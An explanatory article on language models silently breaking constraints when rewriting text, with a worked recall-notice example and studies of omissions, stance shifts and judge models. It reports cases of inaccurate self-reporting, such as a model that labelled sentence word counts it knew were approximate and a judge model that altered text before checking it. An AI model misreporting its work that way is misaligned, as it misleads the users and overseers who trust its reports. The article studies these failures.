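# Silent constraint violation by language models in text rewriting tasks

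## What a rewriting task requires and when a violation is silent

People use large language models to rewrite existing text, for example to shorten a report, put a contract clause into plain words or tidy the grammar of an email. Each request comes with constraints, which are conditions the rewrite must satisfy. The user states some of them, such as a word limit or a date that has to stay, and takes others for granted. A silent constraint violation occurs when the model breaks a constraint and its reply does not disclose the break. The rewrite may read fluently but leave out a fact, invent one or change a detail.

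### Rewriting and free writing

Shu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *RewriteLM*, describe rewriting as modifying a given text, the source, to meet a user's requirement. Their test collection of 1,629 examples includes requests to paraphrase a text, make it more formal, shorten it or expand it. Rewriting also includes simplifying a text for a particular group of readers, converting it to another format, and polishing it, which can mean anything from fixing grammar to making a paper more persuasive. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, groups translation, annotation and reformatting as transformations. It instructs the model to change only what the user or developer asked it to change.

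A model rewriting a text has less choice over content than one writing a story from scratch, because the source determines most of it, even when nearly every sentence is reworded. Shu and colleagues collected human-written paraphrases that show how much wording can change without changing the content. The words inserted, deleted or replaced came to 54% of the length of the source, yet an automatic scorer that estimates whether one text follows from another gave the paraphrases the top score of 1 in both directions, source to rewrite and rewrite to source.

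Some requests ask for a change of content. *Dr Genré* (Li, Nham and colleagues, 2025) separates stylistic rewriting, which introduces no new information, from factual correction, where the user wants certain claims replaced. In its example, a text about the painter Bob Ross says that Annette Kowalski's date of birth is unknown. A model that supplies the date must also correct a later sentence about the age difference between her and Ross, or the text will contradict itself. It should still leave unrelated details alone, such as Ross's cause of death. A request about tone can also require a change of content. One of the five kinds of polishing in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) asks for more cautious claims, so a model that changes "will" to "may" is following the request, though the same change would be an error if the user had asked it to fix the grammar.

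Models can easily make such errors because they normally write out the whole new version, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, including the sentences that a person editing the document would leave untouched. Liu (2026), in *Copy-as-Decode*, notes that this means the model can change passages that the edit should have left as they were. *HyperEdit* (2025) attributes over-editing, which is changing more of a text than the request calls for, to training that put following instructions first.

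### An invented recall notice

The notice below is invented, as are the company and the product. It runs to just over 100 words.

> Larkmere Foods is recalling one-litre cartons of Larkmere Oat Drink with lot number 4471 or 4482, which retailers sold between 3 March and 21 April 2026. A manufacturing defect stops the cap from resealing, so bacteria can enter the carton. An affected carton may cause stomach illness, but only if opened. Do not taste the drink to check whether it has spoiled. Consumers who want a full refund should return the carton to the retailer by 30 June 2026. More information is available from the Larkmere customer care team on 0808 157 0142.

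The company asks a model to put this into plain language in under 90 words and to give no new advice. Its request names eight items that must stay: the product name, the first lot number, the second lot number, the sale dates, the condition "only if opened", the "do not taste" warning, the refund deadline and the phone number. The model returns this:

> We are recalling Larkmere Oat Drink from lots 4471 and 4482, sold between 3 March and 21 April 2026. The cap does not close properly, so bacteria can get in. The drink will cause stomach illness. Do not taste it to see if it has gone off. If you have drunk any, consult your doctor. For a full refund, take the carton back to the shop by 30 June 2026. Call 0808 157 0142 with any questions.

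The rewrite is shorter than the source (77 words), easier to read, and keeps seven of the eight items. However, it omits the condition, adds advice about a doctor, and changes "may" to "will". The word limit did not force these changes. Removing the sentence about the doctor and replacing the third sentence with "The drink may cause stomach illness, but only if opened" brings the notice to 73 words.

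Real recall notices face the same two pressures. The US rule on recalls of food, drugs and similar products, *Recall communications* in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), asks firms to be brief but also to give lot numbers, the reason for the recall and specific instructions. It also rules out any statement that may detract from the message, and stray advice fits that description. The European Commission's *Product Safety Recall* template for consumer products tells firms to avoid expressions that make a risk sound smaller, such as "in specific situations", and a drafter might worry that "only if opened" comes close to that. But the firm and its lawyers decide what belongs in a notice, so once the firm has put the condition in the source and named it in the request, the model may not drop it.

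### Omissions, additions and alterations

An omission is required content that the source has and the rewrite lacks. The definition is limited to required content because every shortened text loses something. The plain-language notice also lost "one-litre" and "customer care team", but neither counts as an omission, since the request did not name them and a reader can do without them. Vendeville, Ermakova and De Loor (2025), in *Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification*, express this distinction with sets. F_src is the set of facts in the source, F_gen the facts in the generated text and F_imp the facts that matter for the purpose of the rewrite. A fact in F_src that is missing from F_gen is a harmful loss if it belongs to F_imp, and ordinary summarising otherwise. F_imp depends on the reader. A technical detail that a language learner can skip may be crucial to a non-expert trying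 to understand the document.

Omitting even a short phrase can change what a text means. In *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification*, Devaraj, Sheffield and colleagues (2022) found an example in a collection drawn from Wikipedia and its Simple English edition. The original sentence, from a licence, allows people to add short cover passages to a list "in the Modified Version" of a document. The simplified sentence omits those four words, so it also allows people to add the passages to the original document, which the licence implicitly forbids. The phrase "only if opened" sets a similar limit in the recall notice.

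An addition is content that the source does not support and the request did not ask for. It can be as small as a number. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) reports that models filled in ages when rewriting patients' accounts of their symptoms. New content is not always a fault. Vendeville and colleagues count a new fact that the reader needs, such as the definition of a technical term, as clarification. "Consult your doctor" might pass as clarification if the company had not ruled out new advice.

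In an alteration, the content is still present but its meaning has changed, as when "may" becomes "will". Devaraj and colleagues call the three errors deletion, insertion and substitution. Their example of substitution is a shelter that houses 100 cats and 200 dogs in one version and 200 of each in the other. The categories can overlap. Removing "only if opened" from a sentence counts here as an omission, because an item on the list is missing, but it also broadens the claim and so could be called an alteration.

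### Stated and implied constraints, and how to check them

The company specified the eight items, the word limit, plain language and no new advice. It did not ask the model to keep the hazard as uncertain as it was in the source. That constraint is implied, because a company that asks for plain language does not want a possible illness presented as certain.

A study of program code suggests that models often break requirements that a request leaves out. *DevIntent* (2026) removed some of the requirements from full task descriptions and checked whether the models' solutions met them anyway. Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke the requirement left in the description in 5.7% of solutions. Among solutions that passed the tests for the stated part, 42.9% broke the first hidden requirement. GPT-4.1 did about the same (7.3% and 44.1%). The comparison is harsh on the models, since some hidden requirements, such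 as returning results in ascending order, are hard to guess from the shortened description. A rewriting model has the advantage that the source contains the content it has to preserve, but it still has to work out which parts matter.

Constraints also differ in who or what can check them. A verifier, meaning a fixed program, can count 77 words or search for "4471". *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) builds a test from 36 constraints of this type. It excludes a candidate about anagrams because checking it would require knowing which letter sequences are English words. Other constraints require judgement, and real rules mix the two types. The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Guidelines and Requirements for Mandatory Recall Notices* (2012) require the word "recall" in the heading and the text, which a program can confirm. They also call for language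 that the targeted consumers readily understand.

Checking whether a rewrite preserves meaning requires judgement. A search for "opened" would catch the faulty notice above, but it would pass a notice that warned of illness "whether or not you have opened the carton", which contains the word and reverses the condition. Human judgement does not always settle the question either. The annotators in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* agreed that polishing seldom changed the meaning of a claim, but disagreed about which claims it had changed.

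### Four kinds of reply

Whether a violation is silent depends on what the model tells the user, either with the rewritten text or instead of it. In the recall notice example, the model can reply in four ways.

| Reply | What the company receives |
|---|---|
| Compliance | A notice that meets every constraint |
| Announced failure | The faulty notice with a remark that it leaves out "only if opened", or a refusal, an error message or a question about which item to cut |
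| Undisclosed failure | The faulty notice and nothing else |
| Undisclosed failure with a claim of compliance | The faulty notice and the sentence "This version keeps all eight items and adds no advice" |

The last two rows are silent violations. Each constraint is judged separately, so if a reply mentions the missing condition but not the missing advice about a doctor, the violation involving the advice is still silent. The false claim in the final row can do further harm by giving the company a reason to skip its own check.

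OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a real case of that kind. A user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote the letter and put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, though the counts were wrong.

Vague caveats are harder to classify. One example in OpenAI's Model Spec is a poem whose lines must each have 9 or 13 syllables. OpenAI approves of a reply in which the model says it tried to meet the count and suggests that the user double-check, but marks the same poem without that remark as a violation. The remark leaves open whether the poem fails, but it identifies the constraint at risk, so it works as a weak announcement. "Please review before use" under a recall notice identifies no constraint. The Model Spec has since been revised. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the August 2026 version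 has a new section headed "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

Models differ widely in how often they announce a failure. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* includes a test in which 15 models had to write without a forbidden letter. GPT-5.2 failed 493 times, and in 443 of those cases it said that the task was infeasible. DeepSeek V4 Pro failed 628 times and refused in three of those cases. The verifier scored refusals as failures because the explanations contained the forbidden letter. A failure rate computed by a program therefore does not distinguish silent failures from announced ones.

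A rewriting request can leave no room for a warning. OpenAI tells its models to comment on problems they notice in a source when they are chatting with a person, but to return the transformed text without comment when another program will use the output. That rule concerns flaws in the source, such as a bug in code. But if a company has a model rewrite recall notices and accepts "only the rewritten text", the model also has nowhere to report that its rewrite dropped a condition.

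### Three meanings of awareness

Saying that a model "knew" it had broken a constraint can mean that it volunteers a warning, that it answers correctly when asked about the draft afterwards, or that its internal activity carries a signal of the failure that a researcher could detect. A model can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others. In the letter with the false word counts, the model gave no warning, but when OpenAI's researchers then asked for a report on its own compliance, it reported that it had missed the counts. The violation was still silent for the user who saw only the letter. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) describes a related gap, in which models restate constraints that their own work breaks.

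In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) measured behaviour, verbal report and internal signal in one experiment. He trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, to write recipes without five common ingredients. After training, the model followed this rule far more often but was less able to state it. The share of dishes that left out all five ingredients rose from 4% to about 90%. When asked to list ingredients that it would avoid but a traditional chef would use, the model named an average of 0.48 of the five before training and 0.16 or 0.07 afterwards, depending on the training method.

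Agarwal also trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from the model's internal activity which ingredients a recipe would leave out. The best probe was right 83.8% of the time, compared with 77.4% for a guess based only on how often each ingredient was missing overall. The model's own answers about what it would cook with were more accurate than either, at 87.8%. Whether the model answers correctly when asked therefore depends on the question. The recipe task also differs from rewriting, because naming a learned rule is a different task from noticing that a particular draft has broken one.

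"Silent" describes the reply and does not imply intent or deceit. When the model in OpenAI's confession experiments broke an instruction and failed to report it when asked, the cause was almost always confusion, either because the instruction was ambiguous or because the model had not registered a mistake. The letter with the false counts is less innocent, because the model's reasoning before the answer included statements that exact counts were hard to ensure and that it would approximate, yet it labelled the sentences "(12)" and "(18)". A user who saw only the finished letter could not have distinguished this from an honest miscount.

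## What models drop, add and change in a single rewrite

Models asked to edit a text often change what it says, even when told to preserve its meaning. How often this happens depends on the kind of text, its length and what counts as a change. The evidence comes from experiments in which models rewrote student essays, social media posts, personal stories, arguments and scientific claims, each in a single pass.

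### Student essays

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares models' edits with writers' own. It uses 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Each student revised a first draft after an expert commented on it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The students' revisions give a rough idea of what they would have wanted from an editor.

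The models received five kinds of request. Two asked for new material, one by finishing an essay from its first paragraph and the other by expanding an essay. The other three asked for a general revision, a "minimal" edit and a grammar revision. The "minimal" label is misleading because that prompt told the model to rewrite the essay and keep to a similar word count. Only the grammar prompt asked for a narrow edit, so only that prompt tests whether the models could avoid making broader changes.

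In the general revisions, the models replaced far more words than the students did. Abdulhai and colleagues measured this with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares how often each word occurs in two texts. It is 0 when the frequencies are identical and rises as the texts share fewer words. The students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3, while Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged 0.476 and GPT-5 mini reached nearly three times the human level. Even the minimal edits cut pronouns by 31% to 56%, whereas the students typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%.

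In some essays, the new wording changed the meaning. One student's introduction listed four objections to self-driving cars: they do not eliminate accidents, people need time to learn the technology, other industries would lose profit, and the software cannot handle some decisions. GPT-5 mini's general revision reduced all four to a remark that the technology is imperfect and needs development and regulation. It also added a call for continued investment.

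The grammar request produced a worse error. A student had written that America is perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". In Claude Haiku's version, America is not ready "until we can implement them efficiently", because "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". The first change adds a condition to the student's conclusion, and the second reverses the comparison, so the reason now undercuts the conclusion. The model also deleted "perhaps" and added a claim that tension over the new cars will last until production costs fall. These changes all occur within two sentences, and none corrects a grammatical mistake.

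Abdulhai and colleagues write that models frequently changed writers' conclusions under the minimal and grammar requests, but they support this with examples rather than a count. Their paper also reports a rise of nearly 70% in essays that take no side, but this figure does not measure rewriting. It comes from a separate experiment in which people wrote new essays and could let a model generate much of the text.

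### What an embedding distance can show

Abdulhai and colleagues used embeddings to measure the shift in meaning across all the essays. An embedding model converts a text into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and gives similar vectors to texts with similar content. The researchers used the distance between the vectors of a draft and its revision to measure how much the text changed. They also plotted the vectors on a flat chart, using the two directions along which the texts varied most. The students' revisions moved short distances in different directions, while the models' revisions generally moved further and in a common direction, into a region where no student's essay lay.

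Grammar edits were a partial exception, because asking for grammar alone did restrain the models. With one embedding model, MiniLM, the reported shift for grammar edits was 0.039 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.051 for GPT-5 mini. The same two models' minimal edits scored between 0.24 and 0.35, roughly five to nine times as much.

Some of the remaining shift probably came from the expert's comments, which covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording. A model given those comments and asked to fix the grammar has conflicting instructions. Adding the comments roughly tripled the shift in grammar edits as measured with a second embedding model, from 0.012 to 0.033 for Gemini and from 0.013 to 0.042 for GPT-5 mini.

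An embedding distance mixes subject, tone, style and claims in one number, so it does not identify what changed. A formal rewrite that keeps every fact can move the vector a long way, while deleting "only if opened" from a recall notice may hardly move it, because nearly all the other words remain. The distances show that models revise more heavily and more uniformly than students do, but they cannot be used to count omissions or alterations.

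Van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, used the same instrument, MiniLM, to support the opposite conclusion. He compared personal stories with rewrites by three models using cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two texts' vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. The average was between 0.84 and 0.90, depending on the model, compared with 0.22 for random pairs of texts. He took this as confirmation that the rewrites changed form rather than content.

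The two results are compatible because the studies used different baselines. Abdulhai and colleagues compared models with human editors and found that the models changed more. The second study used a pair of unrelated texts as its baseline, and a rewrite of a story about a break-up will always resemble the original more than a story about something else does. Neither comparison shows whether a rewrite kept a particular fact.

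### Posts on contested topics

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) measured whether rewriting a text changed the opinion its author had expressed. They tested nine models on 13 topics. In one task the models improved Twitter posts, and in the other they turned written arguments into posts. The researchers gave every model standing instructions to keep the user's voice and meaning, then asked it to improve the post, polish it or make it more engaging.

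Every text received a score from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). To compute it, the researchers took texts that people had already labelled and averaged the embeddings of each side. A classifier compared a new text with both averages and converted the two similarities, s_for and s_against, into a confidence that the text was in favour:

p = exp(s_for / T) / (exp(s_for / T) + exp(s_against / T))

T controls how sharply the confidence responds to a difference between the similarities. The final score combined five such classifiers, each with its own embedding model, and gave more weight to the more accurate ones. The shift from a rewrite was β = y − x, where x is the original's score and y is the rewrite's. A positive β means the text moved towards "in favour". On the Twitter posts, the combined classifiers identified the author's side correctly 86.6% of the time, and accuracy was lowest for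 feminism, at 81.6%.

A post's score can rise because the rewrite states its position more plainly, without any change of opinion. One person wrote ironically that wanting a better world for everyone "makes me ugly", and added the hashtag #feminist. Llama 3.1 8B rewrote this as a proud declaration, and the score rose from 0.704 to 0.965, although both versions support feminism. If models only made positions plainer, supporters' scores would rise and opponents' would fall, and the two effects would tend to cancel out in a balanced sample. In the experiment, however, the average moved in one direction on most topics. Gemma 3 12B shifted posts towards "in favour" on five of the six Twitter topics and against atheism, and the other models showed broadly similar patterns. Across both tasks, according to the University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation*,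 the models favoured gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism, and pushed against atheism and the death penalty.

Tsirtsis and colleagues excluded rewrites that crossed to the other side from their main analysis, because they assumed an author would be unlikely to publish them, and reported these reversals separately. The table gives the percentages for Gemma 3 12B, a small model that anyone can download, and gpt-5.6-luna, the newest model in the experiment and the only proprietary one.

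| Topic of the post | Gemma 3 12B: against → in favour | Gemma 3 12B: in favour → against | gpt-5.6-luna: against → in favour | gpt-5.6-luna: in favour → against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| Abortion | 16.6% | 1.7% | 5.6% | 0.9% |
| Hillary Clinton | 11.7% | 0.7% | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| Donald Trump | 7.7% | 7.9% | 3.6% | 2.7% |
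| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |

The newer model reversed the stance of far fewer posts, but the classifiers still labeled nearly a fifth of its rewrites of posts against feminism as supportive. When turning arguments into posts, it reversed 20.8% of arguments against gun control and 11.2% of arguments for the death penalty.

Some of these reversals may be classifier mistakes, and the experiment has no human editors' rewrites to show how many to expect. Errors equally likely in both directions could not produce the gap between 18.8% and 0.9%, but a classifier that tends to classify polite, polished language as support for feminism could produce part of it.

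Other reversals are easy to spot from the hashtag alone. One author mocked reports of melting ice as "SO ALARMING" and added the hashtag #climatechangehoax. Ministral 3 8B took the sarcasm literally, changed the hashtag to #ClimateAction and added a reference to new research. Llama 3.1 8B replaced #AbortionIsMurder with #ProChoice. Smaller shifts that keep the post on the author's side are harder to notice.

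Telling the models to keep the user's meaning did not prevent the shifts. The experiment cannot show how much the instruction helped, because every model received it.

### Personal stories and arguments

Van Nuenen's study of personal stories did compare instructions. He gave 300 stories, averaging 244 words, to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The stories came from sources such as oral history transcripts and Reddit. One prompt asked the model to improve the story while preserving its meaning, another to improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone, and a third simply to rewrite it. He measured 13 features of style, such as word length and the frequency of contractions.

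With the first prompt, all 13 features moved in the same direction in all three models. Contractions fell by 31%, first-person pronouns fell by 9% and commas rose by 67%. Van Nuenen compared the prompts using Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by a standard deviation so that features on different scales can be compared. By convention, 0.8 is large. The average effect size was 1.11 with the first prompt and 0.76 with the voice-preserving prompt, a reduction of 32%. With the voice-preserving prompt, the features still moved in the same direction as with the first prompt in 85% of cases.

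The voice-preserving prompt reduced the effects on word length and emotional vocabulary by about 55%, but reduced the loss of first-person pronouns by only 10% to 15%. Van Nuenen suggests that users have more control over what a model adds than over what it removes. If the same holds for facts, a general instruction to be faithful will reduce omissions less than embellishments. His experiment measured style, so it does not test this.

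Some of the features are closely tied to content, however. Words and phrases that signal a reason, such as "because" and "as a result", became rarer, even with the voice-preserving prompt. A sentence can imply a reason without "because", so a lower count does not prove that the author's reasons disappeared, but an editor comparing the versions should check for them. Narrators' descriptions of themselves also changed under the same prompt. One narrator wrote that they "genuinely love" to keep people around them happy. Claude turned this into a "deep, almost instinctive need" to see people doing okay, which is a different claim about the narrator's character.

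Invented evidence is a more serious kind of addition. Huber and Niklaus (2025), in *CLEAR*, asked six models to improve argumentative texts from collections that included the student essays Abdulhai and colleagues used. They read ten of Llama 3.1 70B's rewrites from each collection and found that where the original cited references, the model made up more. They do not say how many texts this affected. The model seems to have imitated references as part of the style, but a reader will take each one as support for a claim.

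The same model deleted, on average, less than one whole sentence per student essay, but it merged sentences between five and eight times per essay. The number of sentences that a classifier labelled as premises, meaning reasons offered for a claim, fell by between 4.9 and 8.9. The model may have dropped some of those reasons, but others may survive in merged sentences, where the classifier counts two premises as one. Huber and Niklaus favour the second explanation and conclude that the rewrites did not change the meaning of the texts. However, their automatic measures of meaning covered features such as sentiment and rhetorical structure, and would not detect a missing fact or a false reference.

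### Scientific claims

Human readers found fewer changes in rewritten scientific claims. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, gpt-oss-120b rewrote single claims from research papers under an instruction not to alter their factual content. Four co-authors compared 282 originals with their rewrites, without seeing which request had produced each one. In 81.8% of their 391 judgments, they found the meaning unchanged. That share was lowest (74.5%) when the model was asked to make the claim more convincing to reviewers, and highest (90.0%) when it only inserted one decorative word such as "notably".

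The researchers measured the disagreement between annotators on the 109 claims that two of them had judged. The two gave the same answer for 78.9%. Since 83% of those judgments were "same meaning", two people who answered at random in those proportions would agree about 72% of the time (0.83² + 0.17² = 0.718). Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement, gives credit only for agreement beyond that level:

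κ = (0.789 − 0.718) / (1 − 0.718) ≈ 0.25

That is low, though Gwet's AC1, which assumes less chance agreement when one answer dominates, gives 0.71. The spread between annotators is easier to interpret. One found a change of meaning in 4.7% of claims and another in 32.7%, though the annotators did not all judge the same claims.

The annotators used a narrow definition of change, under which a rewrite failed if some possible evidence would support one version and not the other. Turning "20% better" into "approximately 20% better" counted as a change, but turning "consistently outperforms" into "arguably outperforms" did not, because the guidelines classed it as a shift in tone. Claude Haiku's deletion of "perhaps" from the student's conclusion would probably have passed under that rule.

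The sampling also favoured a low rate. Before drawing the cautious rewrites for annotation, the researchers excluded those in which the model had put a hedge such as "roughly" just before a number or comparison. This removed 26.3% of the cautious rewrites, many of which would have counted as changed under the annotators' guidelines. The annotators did not judge the grammar and fluency rewrites, so there is no human estimate for the lightest kinds of edit.

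### Why the results differ

Length explains part of the gap between the claims and the essays, because changes that are uncommon in single sentences can be common in texts made of many. If each sentence independently has an 18.2% chance of changing in meaning, which is the overall rate for the scientific claims, a ten-sentence text has an 87% chance of containing at least one change (1 − 0.818¹⁰). At the most lenient annotator's rate of 4.7%, the chance is still 38%. These figures are only illustrative, because real sentences are not independent and the rate will vary with the request. Longer documents and repeated edits give a model more opportunities to change the meaning.

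The posts were short too, yet models reversed many of them, so the type of text must also matter. A scientific claim usually names its subject and states a number or a comparison, which gives the model something definite to copy. A post may depend on irony or a hashtag, so the model has to work out the author's position before it can preserve it. The requests also differed, and "Make the following post more engaging" gives a model more reason to change the tone than a request to correct grammar.

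The third difference is the definition of "changed". An embedding distance measures general drift, a stance score measures movement towards one side of a debate, and the annotators' rule counts differences that evidence could settle. In the faulty recall notice, a stance score would have nothing to measure, and the embedding distance might be small because the notice still concerns the same product and hazard. The annotators' rule would catch the missing condition, because a sealed carton that made nobody ill would fit the original warning but contradict the rewrite. That rule is the most useful of the three for someone who needs particular facts preserved, provided they also count shifts in certainty, such as from "may" to "will".

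### Proposed causes

One explanation is that models pull a text towards typical, polished prose, and there is good evidence that rewrites move in that direction. In van Nuenen's experiment, the rewrites resembled one another more than the original stories did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reduced the variation between stories in 78% of 58 stylistic features. GPT-2, an early language model, predicted the words of the rewrites better than those of the originals. Van Nuenen also tried to match each rewrite to its source by style alone. He succeeded for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites and less than 2% of those by the other two models, compared with 0.3% expected by chance.

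A pull towards the middle should also make very formal texts a little less formal, though the evidence for this is weaker. Van Nuenen writes that contractions rose slightly in the most formal group of stories, but the effect he reports for that group is a small decrease. He also notes that he cannot tell from his design whether the pull comes from the text that models first learn from or from later training on how to respond to users.

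Opinions may follow a similar pattern. Tsirtsis and colleagues asked each model to write a statement on every topic and compared those statements with the shifts in the rewritten posts. The correlation was moderate (r = 0.41), so a model's stated opinions predict its edits only in part. Atheism is an exception, since the models wrote favourably about it but tended to shift posts against it. The researchers also told Gemma 3 12B to support conservative or liberal views to varying degrees. Its shift in favour of abortion weakened and then reversed as the instruction became more conservative. This shows that a political leaning in the instructions can carry over into an edit, but not that the same mechanism produces the shifts when the instructions are neutral.

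A different explanation is that the model replaces details in the source with facts from its training. *Constraint Poisoning and Parametric Memory Override* (2026) describes a case in which Gemini 1.5 Pro was used to edit an 8,000-word manuscript on the history of homeopathy. The manuscript dated a book "c. 1881", and the instructions forbade outside information, but the model repeatedly changed the date to the full publication range, 1879 to 1891. Those dates are correct but were not in the source, so they most likely came from the model's training. The error stopped only when the instructions banned the date range and required the exact characters "(c. 1881)".

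Memory cannot explain every wrong date in that manuscript. When asked to correct a claim about the interval between 1830 and c. 1881, the model introduced the year 1884, which is not in the source, and calculated an interval of 54 years from it. The paper describes one manuscript and one older model, and its account of the mechanism is inferred from the output. A proper test of the memory explanation would have models rewrite matched texts about famous and invented subjects, and check whether they change more details in the texts about famous ones.

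The last possible explanation is what training rewards. Abdulhai and colleagues note that developers train models on human ratings of their answers, and suggest that this favours text that most people find convincing over text that keeps one author's meaning. This fits a blind comparison by Huber and Niklaus, in which two reviewers preferred the model's rewrite 79% of the time. Someone comparing two essays for quality has little reason to mark down an invented reference unless they look it up.

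The wording of the request explains little of the change. Van Nuenen found a slightly larger average effect when the prompt asked for a plain rewrite (1.16) than when it asked the model to "improve" the text (1.11). The remaining explanation is the habits a model brings to the task. Testing whether ratings create those habits would require giving the same texts to one model before and after that stage of its training, which neither van Nuenen nor Abdulhai and colleagues did.

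## Writing down what must survive, and how many demands a model can meet at once

General instructions to preserve meaning did not stop models from changing what essays and posts said. A user can instead list each thing the rewrite must keep or avoid, which also gives whoever checks the draft something definite to look for. But the more requirements a rewrite has, the less likely a model is to meet all of them in one draft.

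### A requirement list for the recall notice

The table below splits the company's request into 12 requirements: the eight named items, the three other stated constraints, and the implied requirement that the rewrite describe the hazard with as much uncertainty as the source does. For each requirement, it lists the best check a program could run and what a person or a judge model (a language model that assesses text) would still have to decide.

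| Requirement | What a program can test | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Product name | Search for "Larkmere Oat Drink" | Is this the product under recall? |
| Two lot numbers | Search for "4471" and "4482" | Does the notice say these lots are affected? |
| Sale dates | Search for both dates in several formats | Are they the dates of sale? |
| "Only if opened" | Nothing reliable | Does the notice limit the risk to opened cartons? |
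| "Do not taste" | Search for "taste" | Does the notice forbid it? |
| Refund deadline | Search for 30 June 2026 in several formats | Is it the deadline for refunds? |
| Phone number | Search for the digits, ignoring spaces | Is it the number to call for information? |
| Under 90 words | Count the words | Nothing, once the counting rule is fixed |
| Plain language | Measure word and sentence length | Will consumers understand it? |
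| No new advice | Nothing reliable | Does every instruction come from the source? |
| Hazard stays uncertain | Search for "may", "might" or "could" | Does that word apply to the illness? |

A program that searches for the exact wording of the source wrongly rejects valid paraphrases. For example, "Sold from 3 March to 21 April 2026" means the same as "between 3 March and 21 April 2026". "Unopened cartons will not make you ill" keeps the condition, but a search for "only if opened" would reject it. Converting dates and phone numbers to a standard format before comparing them prevents many of these errors, but conditions and warnings have no standard format.

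The opposite mistake is to pass a draft that has the right words in the wrong roles. For example, a rewrite might say that retailers sold the drink between 3 March and 30 June 2026 and will give refunds until 21 April 2026. Every date on the list is there, but the sale period and the deadline are wrong. Mariya Vasileva found an extreme case in the tests for *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, where one constraint required blocks of code and 82.4% of the responses that passed left them empty.

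For items with a fixed form, a search is better at proving loss than survival. If "4471" appears nowhere in the draft, the rewrite has lost a lot number, but a draft that includes the number could still wrongly describe lot 4471 as safe.

### Dividing the checks between programs and judge models

When code can check a constraint, a program is a better choice than a judge model. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a checker that splits a request into separate constraints. It writes a short program for each constraint that code can check and asks a language model about the others. They tested it on 820 texts, of which 429 broke at least one constraint. When GPT-4.1 judged each text as a whole, it passed 347 of the 429 faulty texts. When it judged the constraints one by one, it passed 81, and when programs checked the constraints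 that code could handle, only 23 passed. One reason for the difference is that GPT-4.1 tended to estimate word counts instead of counting.

In the last 23 mistakes, GPT-4.1 silently altered the text while passing it to the checking program, so the program examined a version that met the constraint. A user can avoid this by giving the draft to the program directly.

In *VERIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) found the same difference between programs and a judge model when each chose which of two responses followed an instruction better. When the responses differed in length, format or keywords, programs chose correctly 60.6% of the time and the judge 31.5%. When the responses differed in style or content, the judge chose correctly 48.1% of the time and programs 13.2%.

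Judge models also pass too many answers when there are many instructions to check. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) cites an experiment by Harada and colleagues in which models had to follow ten instructions at once. A judge model rated 65.7% of the answers as following all ten, but checks by programs found that 21.3% did.

None of this shows how well a judge can tell whether a rewrite has kept the condition "only if opened". The meaning-dependent constraints in the test by Su and colleagues covered only topic and tone, which are easier to assess than a condition on a hazard. A model can also be wrong about which constraints need judgement. GPT-4o-mini, a small model, treated a text's topic as something code could test and wrote a search for the word "education".

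### How joint success falls as constraints are added

Vasileva designed the Constraint Saturation Evaluation (CSE) to measure how many constraints a model can satisfy at once. Each prompt asked for a short text and set 1 to 12 constraints, drawn from 36 types. One example asks for an essay on renewable energy that avoids the letter "e", has exactly three paragraphs, uses no word longer than eight letters, and includes "solar", "carbon" and "wind". Software screened out combinations that no text could satisfy. Programs then made 369,753 checks on the responses of 15 models.

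CSE reports two figures. Suppose a model writes m responses, each with k constraints, and let s_ij be 1 if response i meets constraint j and 0 if it does not. Then:

per-constraint rate = (1/mk) Σ_i Σ_j s_ij

joint success = (1/m) Σ_i Π_j s_ij

The product in the second formula is 1 only if the response satisfies every constraint. A rewrite that keeps seven of eight items therefore counts as 7/8 in the per-constraint average and 0 in the joint success rate.

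Averaged over the models, the per-constraint rate closely followed a simple curve:

rate(k) = 72.0% × 0.922^(k−1)

Each added constraint cut the rate to 92.2% of its previous value. Vasileva fitted the curve to the results for one to eight constraints, and it predicted the results for nine to twelve with an average error of 0.2 percentage points. For eight constraints it gives 72.0% × 0.922⁷, or about 41%, close to the measured 40.7%. The rate of meeting all eight constraints at once was only 5.7%.

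Raising 40.7% to the eighth power gives a much lower figure, 0.08%. This calculation assumes that every model has the same chance of meeting every constraint and that the outcomes are independent, but 40.7% is an average over very different cases. If one model meets 80% of constraints and another meets 2%, their average is 41%. The first would meet all eight about 17% of the time (0.8⁸) and the second almost never, so their average joint success rate would be about 8%, roughly a hundred times the result of raising 41% to the eighth power.

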